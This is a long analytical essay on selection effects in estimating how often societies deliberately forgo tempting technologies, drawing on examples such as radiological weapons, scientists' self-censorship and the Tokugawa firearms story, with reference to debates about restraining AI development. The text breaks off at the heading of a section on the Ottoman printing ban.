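# Selection effects in estimating how often technologies are forgone

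## What a base rate of restraint is and why people want one

The base rate of restraint is the share of technologies that societies deliberately did not build or use, out of all those they could have built and had good reason to want. Restraint here means a decision by a government, firm, profession or other actor not to develop, deploy or use a technology, either temporarily or permanently. People often appeal to this rate, usually without estimating it, when they argue about whether anyone can hold back a dangerous new technology. Some say humanity builds whatever it can, while others say it has turned down many technologies. Both claims are about frequency, so checking them requires counting all the technologies that were feasible and worth wanting, as well as the ones that were forgone.

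Suppose someone wants to know how often people turn down job offers, and six friends each describe an offer they refused. Six is the numerator, the number of cases with the outcome of interest. Calculating a rate also requires the denominator, which here is the number of offers the same circle of friends received. Six refusals out of twelve offers is a rate of one half, while six out of three hundred is one in fifty. The rate also depends on whose offers count. Surgeons and seasonal farm workers probably refuse at different rates, so anyone who wants to predict what a surgeon will do should look at surgeons. A reference class is the set of past cases similar enough to a new one to supply a rate for it. Finally, a friend with a good story about a refusal is more likely to tell it than a friend who said no and forgot about it. This is an example of a selection effect, a distortion that arises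 because some cases are more likely than others to enter the sample.

For technologies, the rate is

R = F / (F + B)

where F is the number of feasible and tempting technologies that someone deliberately did not build or use, and B is the number of feasible and tempting technologies that people did build. F is the numerator and F + B the denominator. A technology is tempting if some identifiable actor could have expected a substantial gain from it.

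The two conditions keep the formula from becoming trivial. Katja Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, gives the example of a machine that spreads caviar on roads. Nobody makes one because nobody wants one. If such machines counted as forgone, R would be close to 1 regardless of how societies treated the technologies that mattered to them. Counting machines that nobody could have made would inflate R in the same way. A technology that nobody thought of belongs in neither F nor B, because nobody decided anything about it. The formula can also be written R = 1 / (1 + B/F), so R depends only on the ratio of the two counts, and a longer list of forgone technologies can't be used to estimate R without an estimate of B.

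### Why the rate matters to forecasts

Forecasters who take the inside view judge a prospect from its own details. If the question is whether governments could slow the development of advanced AI, those details include the commercial rewards, the rivalry between the United States and China and the supply of chips. Forecasters who take the outside view set such details aside and look at how similar cases turned out, usually in the form of a base rate. In Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas recommends adding the outside view to the inside one when judging whether restraint over AI is viable. The question has become more pressing since he wrote. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, analyses which developments would make it harder for governments to restrain AI even if they wanted to.

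Beliefs about the base rate may also affect whether countries hold back. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, gives an example in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). Two rival countries can each rush to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the first country gets there first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes. If the first country's government is sure its rival will rush, it has a reason to rush too, since 50% is better than 60%. If it expects its rival to hold back, it has a strong reason to do the same, since rushing alone would raise the risk from 10% to 50%. Game theorists call this a stag hunt. It differs from the better-known prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does. In a stag hunt, mutual restraint and mutual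 racing are both stable, and what each side expects of the other helps determine which one occurs. Carlsmith warns that expecting defection can bring it about. Such an expectation could come from a general belief that no state has ever passed up a powerful technology.

### What history is supposed to show

Bill Joy, a computer scientist, made an early and much-cited appeal to precedent in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay for *Wired* (2000). He feared what genetics, nanotechnology and robotics might produce, especially things that could copy themselves. He thought defensive shields either could not be built in time or would be as dangerous as the threat. The only alternative he saw was relinquishment, which meant limiting the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. His main evidence that states can do this was that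 the United States had given up developing biological weapons, unilaterally and without preconditions, together with the 1972 convention on biological weapons and the 1993 convention on chemical weapons.

Much of the other history in the essay is about restraint failing. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's defeat had removed the reason for starting it. The Baruch Plan to put atomic energy under international control went to the United Nations in 1946 and never took effect. By 1955 both superpowers had tested hydrogen bombs that an aircraft could deliver. These failures do not contradict Joy's argument, which did not depend on how common relinquishment had been. He needed only one real case, which is enough to put R above zero, and he hoped that more cases would grow into a habit.

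In *The Coming Wave* (2023), Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and now runs Microsoft AI, and Michael Bhaskar describe technology as predisposed to spread widely in waves, with effects that nobody can predict or control. They ask whether humanity has ever said no to a technology, and answer that proliferation is the default and that almost every foundational technology ever invented has become cheaper and easier to use, and has spread. According to SuperSummary's study guide, the book counts only one success, the containment of nuclear weapons, and treats even that as partial. The failures include Elizabeth I's attempt to keep out new knitting machines and the Ottoman Empire's attempt to ban the printing press.

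This argument is about containment, which covers more than restraint. Suleyman (2025), in *An excerpt from Mustafa Suleyman’s The Coming Wave*, defines containment as the ability to control, limit and if necessary close down technologies at any stage of their development or deployment, and says that in some circumstances it means stopping a technology from proliferating in the first place. Both failures just mentioned involved machines that already existed when a ruler moved against them. A survey that starts with invented technologies can include those that people built and later gave up, but not those they decided never to build, so the share it yields is not R.

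A reviewer for the magazine of the computer maker Raspberry Pi adds that the meaning of "containment" shifts from the complete removal of a technology in the first chapter to something close to regulation near the end. The reviewer says containment in the second sense has succeeded many times, including with guns, cars and electrical installations. The same tension is open in the chapter titles, the first of which is "Containment Is Not Possible" and the thirteenth "Containment Must Be Possible". Suleyman thinks decisions made at the source can still shape what follows, so he does not advise giving up.

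The AI company Mechanize went further in 2025, arguing that the course of technology is fixed and citing the many inventions that several people made independently. On that view, R is close to zero for any really valuable technology, and the apparent exceptions are delays.

Grace, a researcher at the group AI Impacts, had already argued against the idea of an inevitable path in 2022, writing that the world "barely pursues any technologies". Some of her examples are worthless machines like the caviar spreader, which she grants would not trouble any serious believer in inevitability. She includes them because an AI system would be just as worthless to anyone who believes it would probably destroy its makers. Her evidence on R is a list of ten kinds of technology that she guesses have substantial economic value, but whose research or uptake appears to be drastically slower than it could be for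 reasons of safety or ethics. The list includes nuclear energy, fracking, genetic modification of foods, geoengineering, human cloning and the development of recreational drugs. In her medical example, the American drug regulator banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed 500,000 people a year worldwide. She concludes from the list that slowing a technology down for the sake of caution is common.

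Grace's "commonplace" is a claim about frequency, as "the default" is in *The Coming Wave*, but it describes a different event. A technology can be drastically slower than it might have been and still be in use in dozens of countries, as nuclear energy is. Grace also uses a case in which nobody was exercising restraint. Alexander Fleming noticed the effect of mould on bacteria in 1928, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illness was killing about 300,000 Americans a year at the time. She uses the case to argue that economic forces are weaker than people suppose, and that a small obstacle can hold up something very valuable. This counts against Mechanize's position but adds nothing to F.

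Maas defines restraint more strictly, as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. He also answers the pessimists with a list of cases. He writes that the track record is imperfect, but better than one would expect if states followed their rational interests, and better than people living at the time often expected. He does not think this makes restraint over AI easy. Some features that seem to have helped in the past, such as long, uncertain development with no profitable products along the way, are weak or missing in AI.

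Carlsmith uses historical examples to show both what restraint can draw on and how it can fail. To show how much effort people can mobilise, he borrows an example from the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the Allied mobilisation in the Second World War, which took 60 to 80 million personnel and about six trillion of today's dollars. For international machinery, he points to the Chemical Weapons Convention, export controls and the International Atomic Energy Agency. He notes that governments already outlaw some kinds of research at home, including certain work on pathogens and chemical weapons. He also warns that the Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for many years despite the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention, which lacked effective means of verification. That convention is one of the two treaties that Joy saw as embodying relinquishment.

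Only some of these precedents are technologies that anyone gave up. The wartime mobilisation shows what determined states can do, but those states were building technologies rather than giving them up. So Carlsmith draws no frequency from the past. He calls thoroughgoing success "a live possibility", thinks a large coalition of states could probably hold off the most dangerous systems for at least a few years, and doubts that pauses could last for decades.

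He also gives two reasons to care less about base rates than the other authors do. The first is an objection to the reference class. He accepts that people's general expectations about regulation carry some weight when they consider regulating AI, but he thinks a technology that might kill everyone is so unusual that it should be considered on its own terms. The second is that someone deciding where to put effort should ask how much good additional effort would do, whatever the overall chance of success. That is correct as a rule for choosing between projects. But it is hard to judge how much an effort would change the odds without some idea of what they are now, and people who have never seen a comparable attempt will take that idea from history or intuition.

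Nuclear weapons appear in nearly all of these accounts but are classified differently. Joy treats them as the great failure, the technology that the physicists could not stop building. Suleyman treats them as the one partial success. Maas counts the 31 to 38 national programmes that states undertook or considered, and classes most of them as abandoned. None of the three has his facts wrong, but the same eighty years of history add one case to B in Joy's account, one qualified case to F in Suleyman's, and sixteen or more cases to F in Maas's.

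### How Maas and AI Impacts compiled their lists

Two collections include more cases than the handful that fit in an essay. Maas began the larger one at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge. He describes it as a survey of "paths untaken" and says it has about 160 candidate cases of technological delay, restraint, and abandonment after development. The entries include his subjective ratings of how strong the restraint was and how well the case transfers to advanced AI. He put the list online unfinished, asked for comments, and has said that many of the cases need much more investigation.

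Maas's essay from the project sorts its examples by apparent cause. The delays include mechanised sawmills in England, which went undeveloped for centuries because many people wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them, and the 250-year ban on firearms under the Tokugawa shoguns of Japan. The abandoned projects include Edward Teller's design for a ten-gigaton bomb, radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft, and OGAS, a Soviet forerunner of the internet that a committee stopped. The causes include treaty commitments, cost and bureaucratic infighting. A few of the delays involved no decision. Weavers, for example, went without the flying shuttle for five thousand years, until 1733, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity. Maas offers all of these as candidates, and F, as defined above, would be the part of the 160 that held up under closer examination.

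AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* (2023) collects a narrower set of cases. It defines a resisted technological temptation as a situation in which an actor might have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but did not pursue it because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect that actor. A firm that drops a product for fear of being sued would not qualify. The researchers look for possible cases by brainstorming, asking other people and searching written work on related topics. They then choose a promising example and answer a standard set of questions about it, including how much value the actor gave up and what caused the resistance.

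AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* (2023) reports the results. Geoengineering, nuclear power in some countries, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers went through the whole procedure, each with an estimate of the value forgone. The report lists eleven more "plausible cases" that AI Impacts had not investigated, including airships, nanotechnology, and the use of nuclear explosions in construction. It separately lists three other uninvestigated cases in which actors seem to have passed up a large gain for other reasons. One of these is the slow start of nuclear weapons research early in the Second World War.

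The two AI Impacts pages and Grace's essay are not independent evidence. Nine of her ten items reappear on the AI Impacts list in some form, and the tenth is a remark that there are probably more examples in fields that scientists find embarrassing. Adding the lists to get a larger F would count many cases twice.

Both collections include a case only if somebody held back. Neither procedure could admit a technology that people went ahead and built, and neither project keeps a separate list of such technologies. This is not a fault, because the projects had other aims. AI Impacts wanted to know under what circumstances ethical concerns and risks to other people can overcome a large incentive, and Maas wanted to show that restraint happens and find out why. The closest to an exception is the entry on nuclear weapons programmes, where Maas gives the number begun or considered and notes that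 most of them ended. A reader can work out a rate from that entry, but only for national programmes to acquire one particular technology. For technologies in general, the lists supply candidates for F but no data for B.

The table shows that the blank matters a good deal. Its three values of F come from the lists, with every entry taken at face value, and each is paired with three invented values of B.

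| Entries counted as F | R if B = 100 | R if B = 1,000 | R if B = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (AI Impacts, investigated) | 2.9% | 0.3% | 0.03% |
| 14 (AI Impacts, investigated and plausible temptations) | 12.3% | 1.4% | 0.14% |
| 160 (Maas, all candidates) | 61.5% | 13.8% | 1.6% |

The existing lists are compatible with every cell in the table. Whether a reader takes the 160 candidates as proof that restraint is common or dismisses them as a few curiosities depends on whether the reader assumes a small or a large B. Solving the formula for B gives B = F(1 − R)/R. If F is 160, a rate of one in ten requires 1,440 tempting technologies that people built, and a rate of one in a hundred requires 15,840. Choosing between those figures would require counting the tempting technologies that people built, using the same rule for what counts as one technology that the compilers used for the forgone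 ones.

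## Why most decisions not to build leave no record

A case can appear on a list like Maas's only if somebody wrote the decision down, somebody kept the document and the compiler found it. The chance of all three for a given kind of case is its record probability. This is close to 1 for an aircraft that flew before the government cancelled it, and close to 0 for an idea that an engineer briefly considered and put aside. If every entry on a list is genuine, the true F is larger than the number of entries, and how much larger depends on how far ideas usually get before people drop them.

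### What an abandoned idea leaves behind

Suppose a chemist at a pesticide company thinks of a compound that would sell well but could harm the people who spray it. She may decide against it on the spot and tell nobody. Her memory is then the only evidence, and nobody has a reason to ask her about it. She may instead mention the idea to a colleague, who talks her out of it. That might leave an email or a line in a notebook. Nobody would file these under a product name, since there is no product, and the company will probably throw them out within a few years.

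If an employee writes a proposal and the research director turns it down, the company has a document with a title, a date and perhaps a reason. Funding agencies likewise hold the applications they reject, and ministries hold the minutes of committees that rejected proposals. These organizations often treat refusals as confidential and have little reason to keep the records for long.

A project that the company funds for two years and then cancels leaves much more, including budgets, contracts, progress reports, a cancellation memo and a dozen people who remember working on it. Suppliers and regulators may also have copies of the documents. If a government ran the project, the files may reach a national archive, though often decades later. A product that the company sells and then withdraws also has customers, press coverage and perhaps a court case, so outsiders can write its history without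 the company's help.

An invented example shows how missing records affect a list of forgone technologies. Suppose people abandon 100 ideas, 60 before anyone writes a proposal, 30 as proposals and 10 as programmes, which here include products already in use.

| Stage at which people drop the idea | Decisions | Record probability | Expected records | Share of records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idea | 60 | 2% | 1.2 | 7% |
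| Proposal | 30 | 20% | 6.0 | 37% |
| Programme | 10 | 90% | 9.0 | 56% |
| All stages | 100 | 16.2% | 16.2 | 100% |

The compiler finds about 16 of the 100 decisions. Over half of those 16 are programmes, which make up only a tenth of the 100. About one is an idea that never reached a proposal, although most of the 100 are such ideas.

The size of the hidden group also has little effect on the list. If people had dropped 600 ideas before the proposal stage instead of 60, the number of decisions would rise from 100 to 640, but the expected number of records only from 16 to 27.

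A compiler who knew the probability of a record at each stage could correct for missing records by dividing each count by that probability. Nine recorded programmes at 90% imply ten programmes, and six recorded proposals at 20% imply thirty. This works badly for the earliest stage, where only 2% of ideas are recorded. Each recorded idea stands for fifty, so finding two instead of one moves the estimate from 50 to 100. With 60 such ideas, the compiler has a 30% chance (0.98 to the power of 60) of finding none and estimating zero. In practice nobody knows these probabilities, and a compiler who assumes 2% when the truth is 1% will, on average, estimate half the real number.

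Missing cases of restraint push R down. Suppose people built 100 tempting technologies over the same period and the compiler finds all of them. The true rate is then 100 out of 200, or 50%, but the list gives 16.2 out of 116.2, or 14%. This assumes that all 100 abandoned ideas were feasible and tempting, which is hardest to check for the ones nobody wrote up.

### Scientists who drop research

Some people will describe what they dropped if an interviewer asks, but some decisions at the earliest stage are apparently hard to remember even for the people who made them. Kempner, Perlis and Merz (2005), in *Science*, set out to survey how often scientists avoid research because it seems too sensitive or dangerous. After ten pilot interviews, they concluded that a survey would not work, because few researchers could easily recall deciding against a line of research.

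The three researchers turned to longer interviews, in which they could explain the question and probe the answers. They approached 95 American academics in often controversial fields, such as microbiology, neuroscience and drug research, and interviewed 41 of them in 2002 and 2003. Nearly half felt constrained by formal rules, but respondents said informal pressures affected them more. Several had chosen to study mice or yeast instead of dogs because they feared animal rights groups. One said that "every microbiologist knows not to make a more virulent pathogen".

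That remark is the closest the study comes to discussing a dangerous technology. Such a rule can work without a committee meeting, so there may be no minutes for a historian to find. The remark also shows why the counting unit matters. If a thousand microbiologists each decide not to make the same pathogen, they have made a thousand decisions but forgone only one technology.

*Forbidden Knowledge* (Kempner, Merz and Bosk, 2011) analysed the same 41 interviews more fully, so the two papers count as one body of evidence. In the later paper, 39% of respondents said that they or their colleagues had chosen not to pursue or publish something because it went against the accepted views of their discipline. This figure includes colleagues' decisions and findings that were completed but not published, so it is not the share of scientists who have dropped a project.

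In one of the interviews, an addiction researcher said that paying cocaine users for clean urine samples worked very well as a treatment. He had raised the idea with his group several times, but each time they decided it was impractical because the public would not accept it, and they never proposed it. The discussions are on record because Kempner happened to interview him.

*The Chilling Effect* (Kempner, 2008) gives figures on what happens to research ideas before they become proposals. In 2003 some members of Congress attacked a group of research grants from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), most of them for work on sexual behaviour. A congressional aide then mistakenly sent the NIH a lobby group's list of more than 250 grants. The NIH defended all of them, and nobody lost any funding. Kempner interviewed 30 of the scientists involved and later surveyed all 162, of whom 82 replied.

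Of those 82, 17% (about 14 people) had dropped studies or chosen not to renew them because they or their administrators thought the work politically unviable. Another 7% had reframed their studies to make them less sensitive. One scientist said the team "kind of sat on" a proposal that had been through review and needed only revision. Any file the agency kept on it would contain an application and some reviewers' comments, but no record of a decision to stop.

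The 17% cannot serve as a rate for scientists in general, because Kempner chose people whom politicians or lobbyists had singled out. The answers also relied on memories two or three years old. Three people declined to take part because they feared that someone might subpoena the data, while eight were eager to speak, so the sample could be biased in either direction. The survey also concerned studies of sexual behaviour, which are not technologies. Still, it is evidence that people abandon work before institutions begin to keep records of it, even when nobody has forbidden the work.

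About half of the respondents (51%) had also removed words such as "gay", "AIDS" and "needle-exchange" from the titles and abstracts of later applications. As one put it, "I do not study sex workers, I study 'women at risk'". If a researcher had used the NIH's public database to compare how many grants contained such words before and after 2003, any fall would have combined projects that scientists gave up with projects they continued under another name. Kempner points out that the rewording makes it difficult to tell from the database whether funding for the field fell.

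More recent surveys suggest that such pressures are widespread, and *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* (2023) concludes from them that censorship out of concern about harm is common. But much of its evidence concerns sanctions against scholars for what they had said or published, and such sanctions are far easier to observe than research that nobody began.

Sociologists also study gaps in knowledge. Kempner and colleagues trace the term "undone science" to David Hess, who uses it for research that could have helped less powerful groups but is missing because science tends to serve the privileged. Not all such gaps result from restraint. If no firm expects to profit from curing a disease of the poor, the disease may go unstudied without anyone having considered the research and turned it down. Counting gaps would therefore overstate restraint, just as counting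 documented refusals understates it. Kempner and colleagues avoid this problem by asking about moments when a researcher made a choice, though they accept that respondents cannot report on questions that never occurred to them.

### Patents under secrecy orders

Some technologies are missing from the public record although an inventor has described them in full. Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1952, the United States government can impose a secrecy order on a patent application if it judges that publishing the invention would harm national security. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces the practice back to at least the 1930s and says the government has used it in many fields, including for a laser method of separating isotopes. According to a 2019 study by Daniel Gross, which Sandberg cites, the orders seem to have kept inventions out of the public domain, and they reduced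 further invention and commercial use even after the government lifted them.

While an order is in force, a complete written description of the invention exists, but an outside compiler has almost no chance of seeing it. The compiler also cannot tell whether the government has shelved the invention or is building it, so the hidden case could belong in either F or B. The people who might have made the later inventions that never appeared did not know about the original, so they could not have decided against building on it. Only the official who imposed the order made a decision, and it was about publication. Treating every invention lost in this way as a forgone technology would overstate F.

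### How radiological weapons entered the record

Even decisions that governments documented carefully can take decades to reach the people who compile lists of forgone technologies. Radiological weapons, the "death dust" on Maas's list, spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies (2020) counts three states that tested them several times and then decided not to deploy them.

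In May 1941 an American government committee named three possible military uses of atomic fission: scattering radioactive material over enemy territory, powering ships, and making a bomb. The Army approved a large programme for the first of these uses in 1948, but the programme seems to have ended by about 1954. Meyer, Bidgood and Potter (2020), in *Death Dust*, compared it with the Soviet programme, which also reached the testing stage. In an interview with Kaplan, also titled *Death Dust*, they gave similar reasons for both endings. The weapons were hard to produce and maintain, they came to look less useful than chemical and nuclear weapons, and neither side thought the other's programme was much of a threat. The American programme also had no production facilities of its own, because making material for nuclear bombs took priority. The Soviet programme had stronger support from senior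 figures and faded once they had gone, by 1958.

Britain considered radiological weapons for about fifteen years without developing any. *A weapon too far* (King 2022) reconstructs the decision from the minutes and reports of defence committees. In 1943 officials in the wartime atomic project thought that such weapons might be relatively humane, since people could leave a contaminated area before they received a fatal dose. The physicist William Marley did much to change that view. His secret reports of 1949 and 1951 set out the practical objections and warned that survivors would die of cancer for years afterwards, which would be politically embarrassing. In November 1953 the Chiefs of Staff ruled out developing the weapons, because they considered them a poor substitute for chemical weapons and did not want to divert resources from nuclear ones. A defence research committee reviewed the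 question in April 1955 and reached the same conclusion.

The United States and the Soviet Union cancelled programmes, and Britain studied the idea and rejected it. For a long time, outsiders could not tell that any of this had happened. The official American report on the atomic bomb in 1945 mentioned that reactor by-products might make a large area uninhabitable, but the subject then almost disappeared from public discussion. Time's *Death Sand* reports that Louis Ridenour, a dean at the University of Illinois, wondered whether the silence meant that the poisons were ineffective or that they were so deadly that governments had suppressed any mention of them, and no public information could settle the question.

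The history of British and American research on radiological weapons emerged over decades. Margaret Gowing hinted at the British research in her 1964 history of the country's atomic project but did not explore it. Barton Bernstein published an account of both countries' work in 1985, about thirty years after both had stopped, but King notes that he did not have files that archives released later. CBS News' *U.S. Pursued Secret Assassination Weapon* reports that the Associated Press requested the American government's records in 1995 and received heavily censored copies twelve years later. These showed that in 1948 the Army had approved research into a radiological weapon for assassinations. Bernstein, who had studied the programme extensively, said he did not think that part of it had been made public before.

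The comparison with the Soviet Union came in 2020, more than sixty years after that programme faded. Meyer, Bidgood and Potter told Kaplan that few analysts in the field read Russian, that Soviet and Russian histories seldom mention the programme, and that the sources are hard to obtain. They had no compelling explanation for the lack of research on the American programme, but suggested that it had been short and that historians had concentrated on nuclear weapons. King's study of Britain followed, and then *Death Dust* (Potter, Bidgood and colleagues, 2023) added Egypt and Iraq.

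In 1985, someone counting one case per state could have found the United States and Britain in Bernstein's article, but would probably have missed the Soviet Union, whose programme had faded 27 years earlier. The record can also shrink. King mentions that officials have recently withdrawn hundreds of files on atomic history from Britain's National Archives. All these cases come from governments that wrote reports and kept minutes, and private firms' decisions not to build are probably even harder to find. Maas suspects that his own survey is an underestimate.

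### When secret building looks like restraint

Secrecy can also put cases on a list where they do not belong, as with the Soviet biological weapons programme that Carlsmith describes. Outsiders could see that the Soviet Union had signed the 1972 convention, but they could not see the programme. When anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed dozens of people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged the programme in 1992. Until then, anyone who took treaty membership as evidence of restraint would have put the Soviet Union in F when it belonged in B.

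A false case of this kind distorts R more than a missing one does. If ten states could have built a weapon and were tempted to, and six appear to have held back, the apparent rate is 60%. If one of the six was building in secret, the true rate is 50%, because the case moves from F to B and the total stays at ten. If the compiler has missed one state that held back, the true rate is seven out of eleven, or 64%. Where N is F + B, correcting a false case lowers R by 1/N, while adding a missing one raises it by (1 − R)/(N + 1), which is always smaller. Missing cases can still have the larger effect overall if there are enough of them.

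A country can also forgo a weapon because it wrongly believes a rival is showing restraint. According to Meyer, Bidgood and Potter in Kaplan, American intelligence had a poor idea of the size of the Soviet radiological programme, which made investing in the American one seem less necessary. This was part of the reason the United States gave up the weapon.

Interviews can also produce false cases of restraint. A microbiologist told Kempner and colleagues that nobody in their right mind would apply for a grant to study the genetics of race. By the time they published the interview, they could point to active interest in that subject. A compiler who relied on the microbiologist's claim would have recorded the research as forgone when scientists were working on it.

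False cases of restraint, where work continued in secret, are more likely to come to light over time than genuine cases that left no record. A large secret programme has sites, suppliers and thousands of employees, and a leak, a defector or an accident can expose it. When one person drops an idea, the evidence disappears once that person forgets it or dies. Recent claims of restraint are therefore the most likely to be false, while more of the genuine cases from older periods have probably been lost. Exposure is less likely for technologies that a few people can develop cheaply in places that are hard to monitor, which Sandberg says bans tend not to stop. A small group that ignored such a ban might never be found out, and the technology would still be counted as a case of restraint.

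## Why the remembered cases are unusual ones

Few people may ever hear of a decision not to build, even when it leaves a record. President Nixon renounced biological weapons publicly in 1969, and Joy could build an essay for a general magazine around that decision. The British Chiefs of Staff rejected radiological weapons in secret, and although historians can now document their decision, few people besides specialists know of it.

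A case is easier to remember and retell if it involves a treaty, a disaster, or a named hero or villain. The same features can make it a poor guide to other cases. Someone who knows only of cases where restraint ended in a treaty may conclude that restraint requires a treaty, although Britain gave up radiological weapons without one.

### Judging frequency from memory

In *Availability* (1973), Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one of their experiments, participants heard a list of 39 names, 19 of famous people of one sex and 20 of less famous people of the other. Some participants then recalled as many names as they could, on average 12.3 of the famous ones and 8.4 of the others. Another 99 judged whether the list contained more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

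In another experiment, participants judged whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. Words are easier to think of by their first letter, and most participants chose the first position, although all five consonants are more common in the third. FORRT's *Availability*, an entry in a database of replications, reports that a team repeated this study in 2016 with about 2,900 participants and found the same error, averaging half a standard deviation. But the error has another possible explanation. Most consonants are more common in the first position, and Tversky and Kahneman picked five of the exceptions. A participant who assumed that the five were typical would have made the same mistake.

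Repetition can also make a group seem larger. Lewandowsky and Smith (1983), in *The effect of increasing the memorability of category instances on estimates of category size*, used lists like those in the names experiment but repeated some of the non-famous names. Participants remembered more of those names and gave higher estimates of how many there had been. A reader who meets the same forgone technology in several books could similarly overestimate how many technologies have been forgone.

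Emir Efendić, a marketing researcher who studies judgments of risk, notes that the theory would fit two mechanisms, since people may go by how many examples they recall or by how easy recalling them feels. If they go by number, listing more forgone technologies should make restraint seem more common. If they go by ease, being asked for a dozen examples could make it seem rarer, because the last few are hard to find. Evidence for the role of ease came from experiments that compared people who had to recall a few examples with people who had to recall many. Replication Index's *Why Are Ease of Retrieval Effects so Hard to Replicate?* (2021), a critic's review of those experiments, concludes that they give the effect no empirical support and says the only registered replication doesn't support it either.

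In the best-known study outside word lists, Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues asked Americans in 1978 how many people died each year from each of 41 causes, after telling them the true figure for one cause as a guide. Participants thought that homicide killed about as many people as stroke, which killed about eleven times as many. They generally overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. Apart from that pattern, they tended to overestimate dramatic causes. Newspapers also gave dramatic deaths far more than their share of coverage, so the study became a standard example of how the news distorts people's sense of risk. When researchers later repeated the study, they found the same slant in newspapers, but participants did not reliably overestimate the dramatic causes. Heavy coverage of a kind of event therefore does not guarantee that people will overestimate how often it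 happens.

The participants in these experiments made quick judgments from memory, while a historian with access to an archive can look things up and notice what is missing. The experiments apply better to an earlier step, when a compiler thinks of candidates or asks colleagues for them, as AI Impacts did. They also apply to readers who form an impression of the rate from whatever examples they know. They suggest that such impressions can be wrong, but not by how much, because nobody knows the true number of forgone technologies the way the experimenters knew the number of names.

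### Why memory can make restraint look rare or common

Maas expects memory to make restraint look rarer than it was. He writes that people remember new weapons and failures of arms control but give little attention to technologies that nobody built. But some successes are famous too, and they make restraint look more common than it was.

Suppose people gave up 20 of 100 tempting technologies and built the other 80, so that R is 20%. An analyst who remembers 5% of the forgone technologies and 20% of the built ones has one of the first kind in mind and sixteen of the second, and will put the rate at 6%. A colleague who has read a lot about arms control treaties may remember half of the forgone technologies and the same 20% of the built ones. That makes ten and sixteen, or 38%. In general,

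remembered F / remembered B = (F / B) × (m_F / m_B)

where m_F and m_B are the chances that the analyst remembers a forgone and a built technology. Only the ratio of the two chances matters. An analyst who forgets 90% of both kinds will have a small sample, but it will not be biased in either direction.

Successful protests are easy to overlook because a campaign that wins quickly gives people little to remember, while one that keeps losing can go on for decades. In 2021 a Harvard team suspended a balloon flight over northern Sweden, a first step towards an experiment in reflecting sunlight, a few weeks after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected in an open letter. The German campaign against nuclear power, by contrast, began in the 1970s, and the last reactors did not close until 2023. If ten campaigns each win after three months and ten each lose after ten years, half of them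 succeed, but the winners account for only 30 of the 1,230 months of campaigning, or 2.4%. Someone who judges by the campaigns in the news in a typical month will therefore think that protest almost never works.

A technology that protesters stopped early may also look, years later, as if it would have failed anyway. People then no longer think of it as forgone or credit the protesters with stopping it. This is a form of hindsight bias, although some projects that collapse after a few weeks of protest really were weak. A quick victory is therefore ambiguous evidence of restraint, but leaving out all such victories would make R too low.

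Famous successes create a different problem, because some are doubtful. Discussions of restraint often cite the Japanese ban on firearms, the Ottoman ban on printing and the Chinese bans on seafaring.

### The Tokugawa ban on firearms

The story of the Japanese ban, which is on Maas's list, is famous in English mostly because of Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979). Perrin, a professor of English at Dartmouth College, argued that the Japanese had mastered firearms by 1575 but turned away from them after 1637 and did without them for more than two centuries. Kirkus Reviews called this the only time in history that anyone had successfully turned back the clock. In a passage that the Nippon Foundation reproduces, Perrin offered Japan as a model for a world trying to control nuclear weapons.

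Japanese historians have disputed the account since the 1980s, and Enomoto (2018) summarises their findings in *Giving Up the Gun?*. An order of 1588 required villagers to hand over their weapons, including guns, but officials mostly enforced it against the carrying of swords, which distinguished warriors from everyone else. Villagers kept guns for hunting and protecting crops. In the main parts of the Kumamoto domain, they owned 1,630 guns in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, an increase of a third during years when, according to Perrin, the Japanese were abandoning them. In 1687 the villagers of the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns and its warriors only 200. After a large revolt in 1637 and 1638, one lord confiscated 324 guns from the surviving rebels, and his successor returned them in 1639.

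These records refute the claim that Japan became almost free of guns, but people used their guns with restraint. A government order of 1610 threatened to kill everyone in a village whose members took up guns, bows or spears in a dispute over land or water. Villages helped decide who could be trusted with a gun. Lords and villagers mostly avoided shooting at each other even during uprisings, when villagers who brought guns fired them as signals.

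A simpler explanation for the decline of guns in warfare is that the wars had ended. *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* (lupusyonderboy, 2021) quotes two historians, Peter Lorge and Conrad Totman, who both argue this. The blogger, who lives in the American South, replies that this is less obvious than it sounds, since his region is peaceful and full of guns. The objection is fair, but it concerns why people in peacetime keep guns or lose interest in them, and the Japanese villagers kept theirs. On this evidence, a compiler should put firearms in Japan in B, with a note that the authorities limited their use.

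The story kept spreading after historians rejected it. Enomoto finds it in works by scholars of arms control, international relations and public health, and most of the English-language accounts draw heavily on Perrin. Authors who rely on Perrin add no evidence to his, so their agreement is not the strong evidence it would be if each had checked the Japanese archives. A reading question for an MIT OpenCourseWare (2003) course on technology and culture assumes the story is true and asks what others can learn from Japan.

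The story was also useful to both sides of the gun control debate, so neither had a reason to check whether the disarmament had happened. Supporters cited Japan as a success. David Kopel, who opposes gun control, accepted the same history and argued that it had taken a dictatorship to disarm the Japanese, so a democracy could learn little from the example.

### The Ottoman ban on printing

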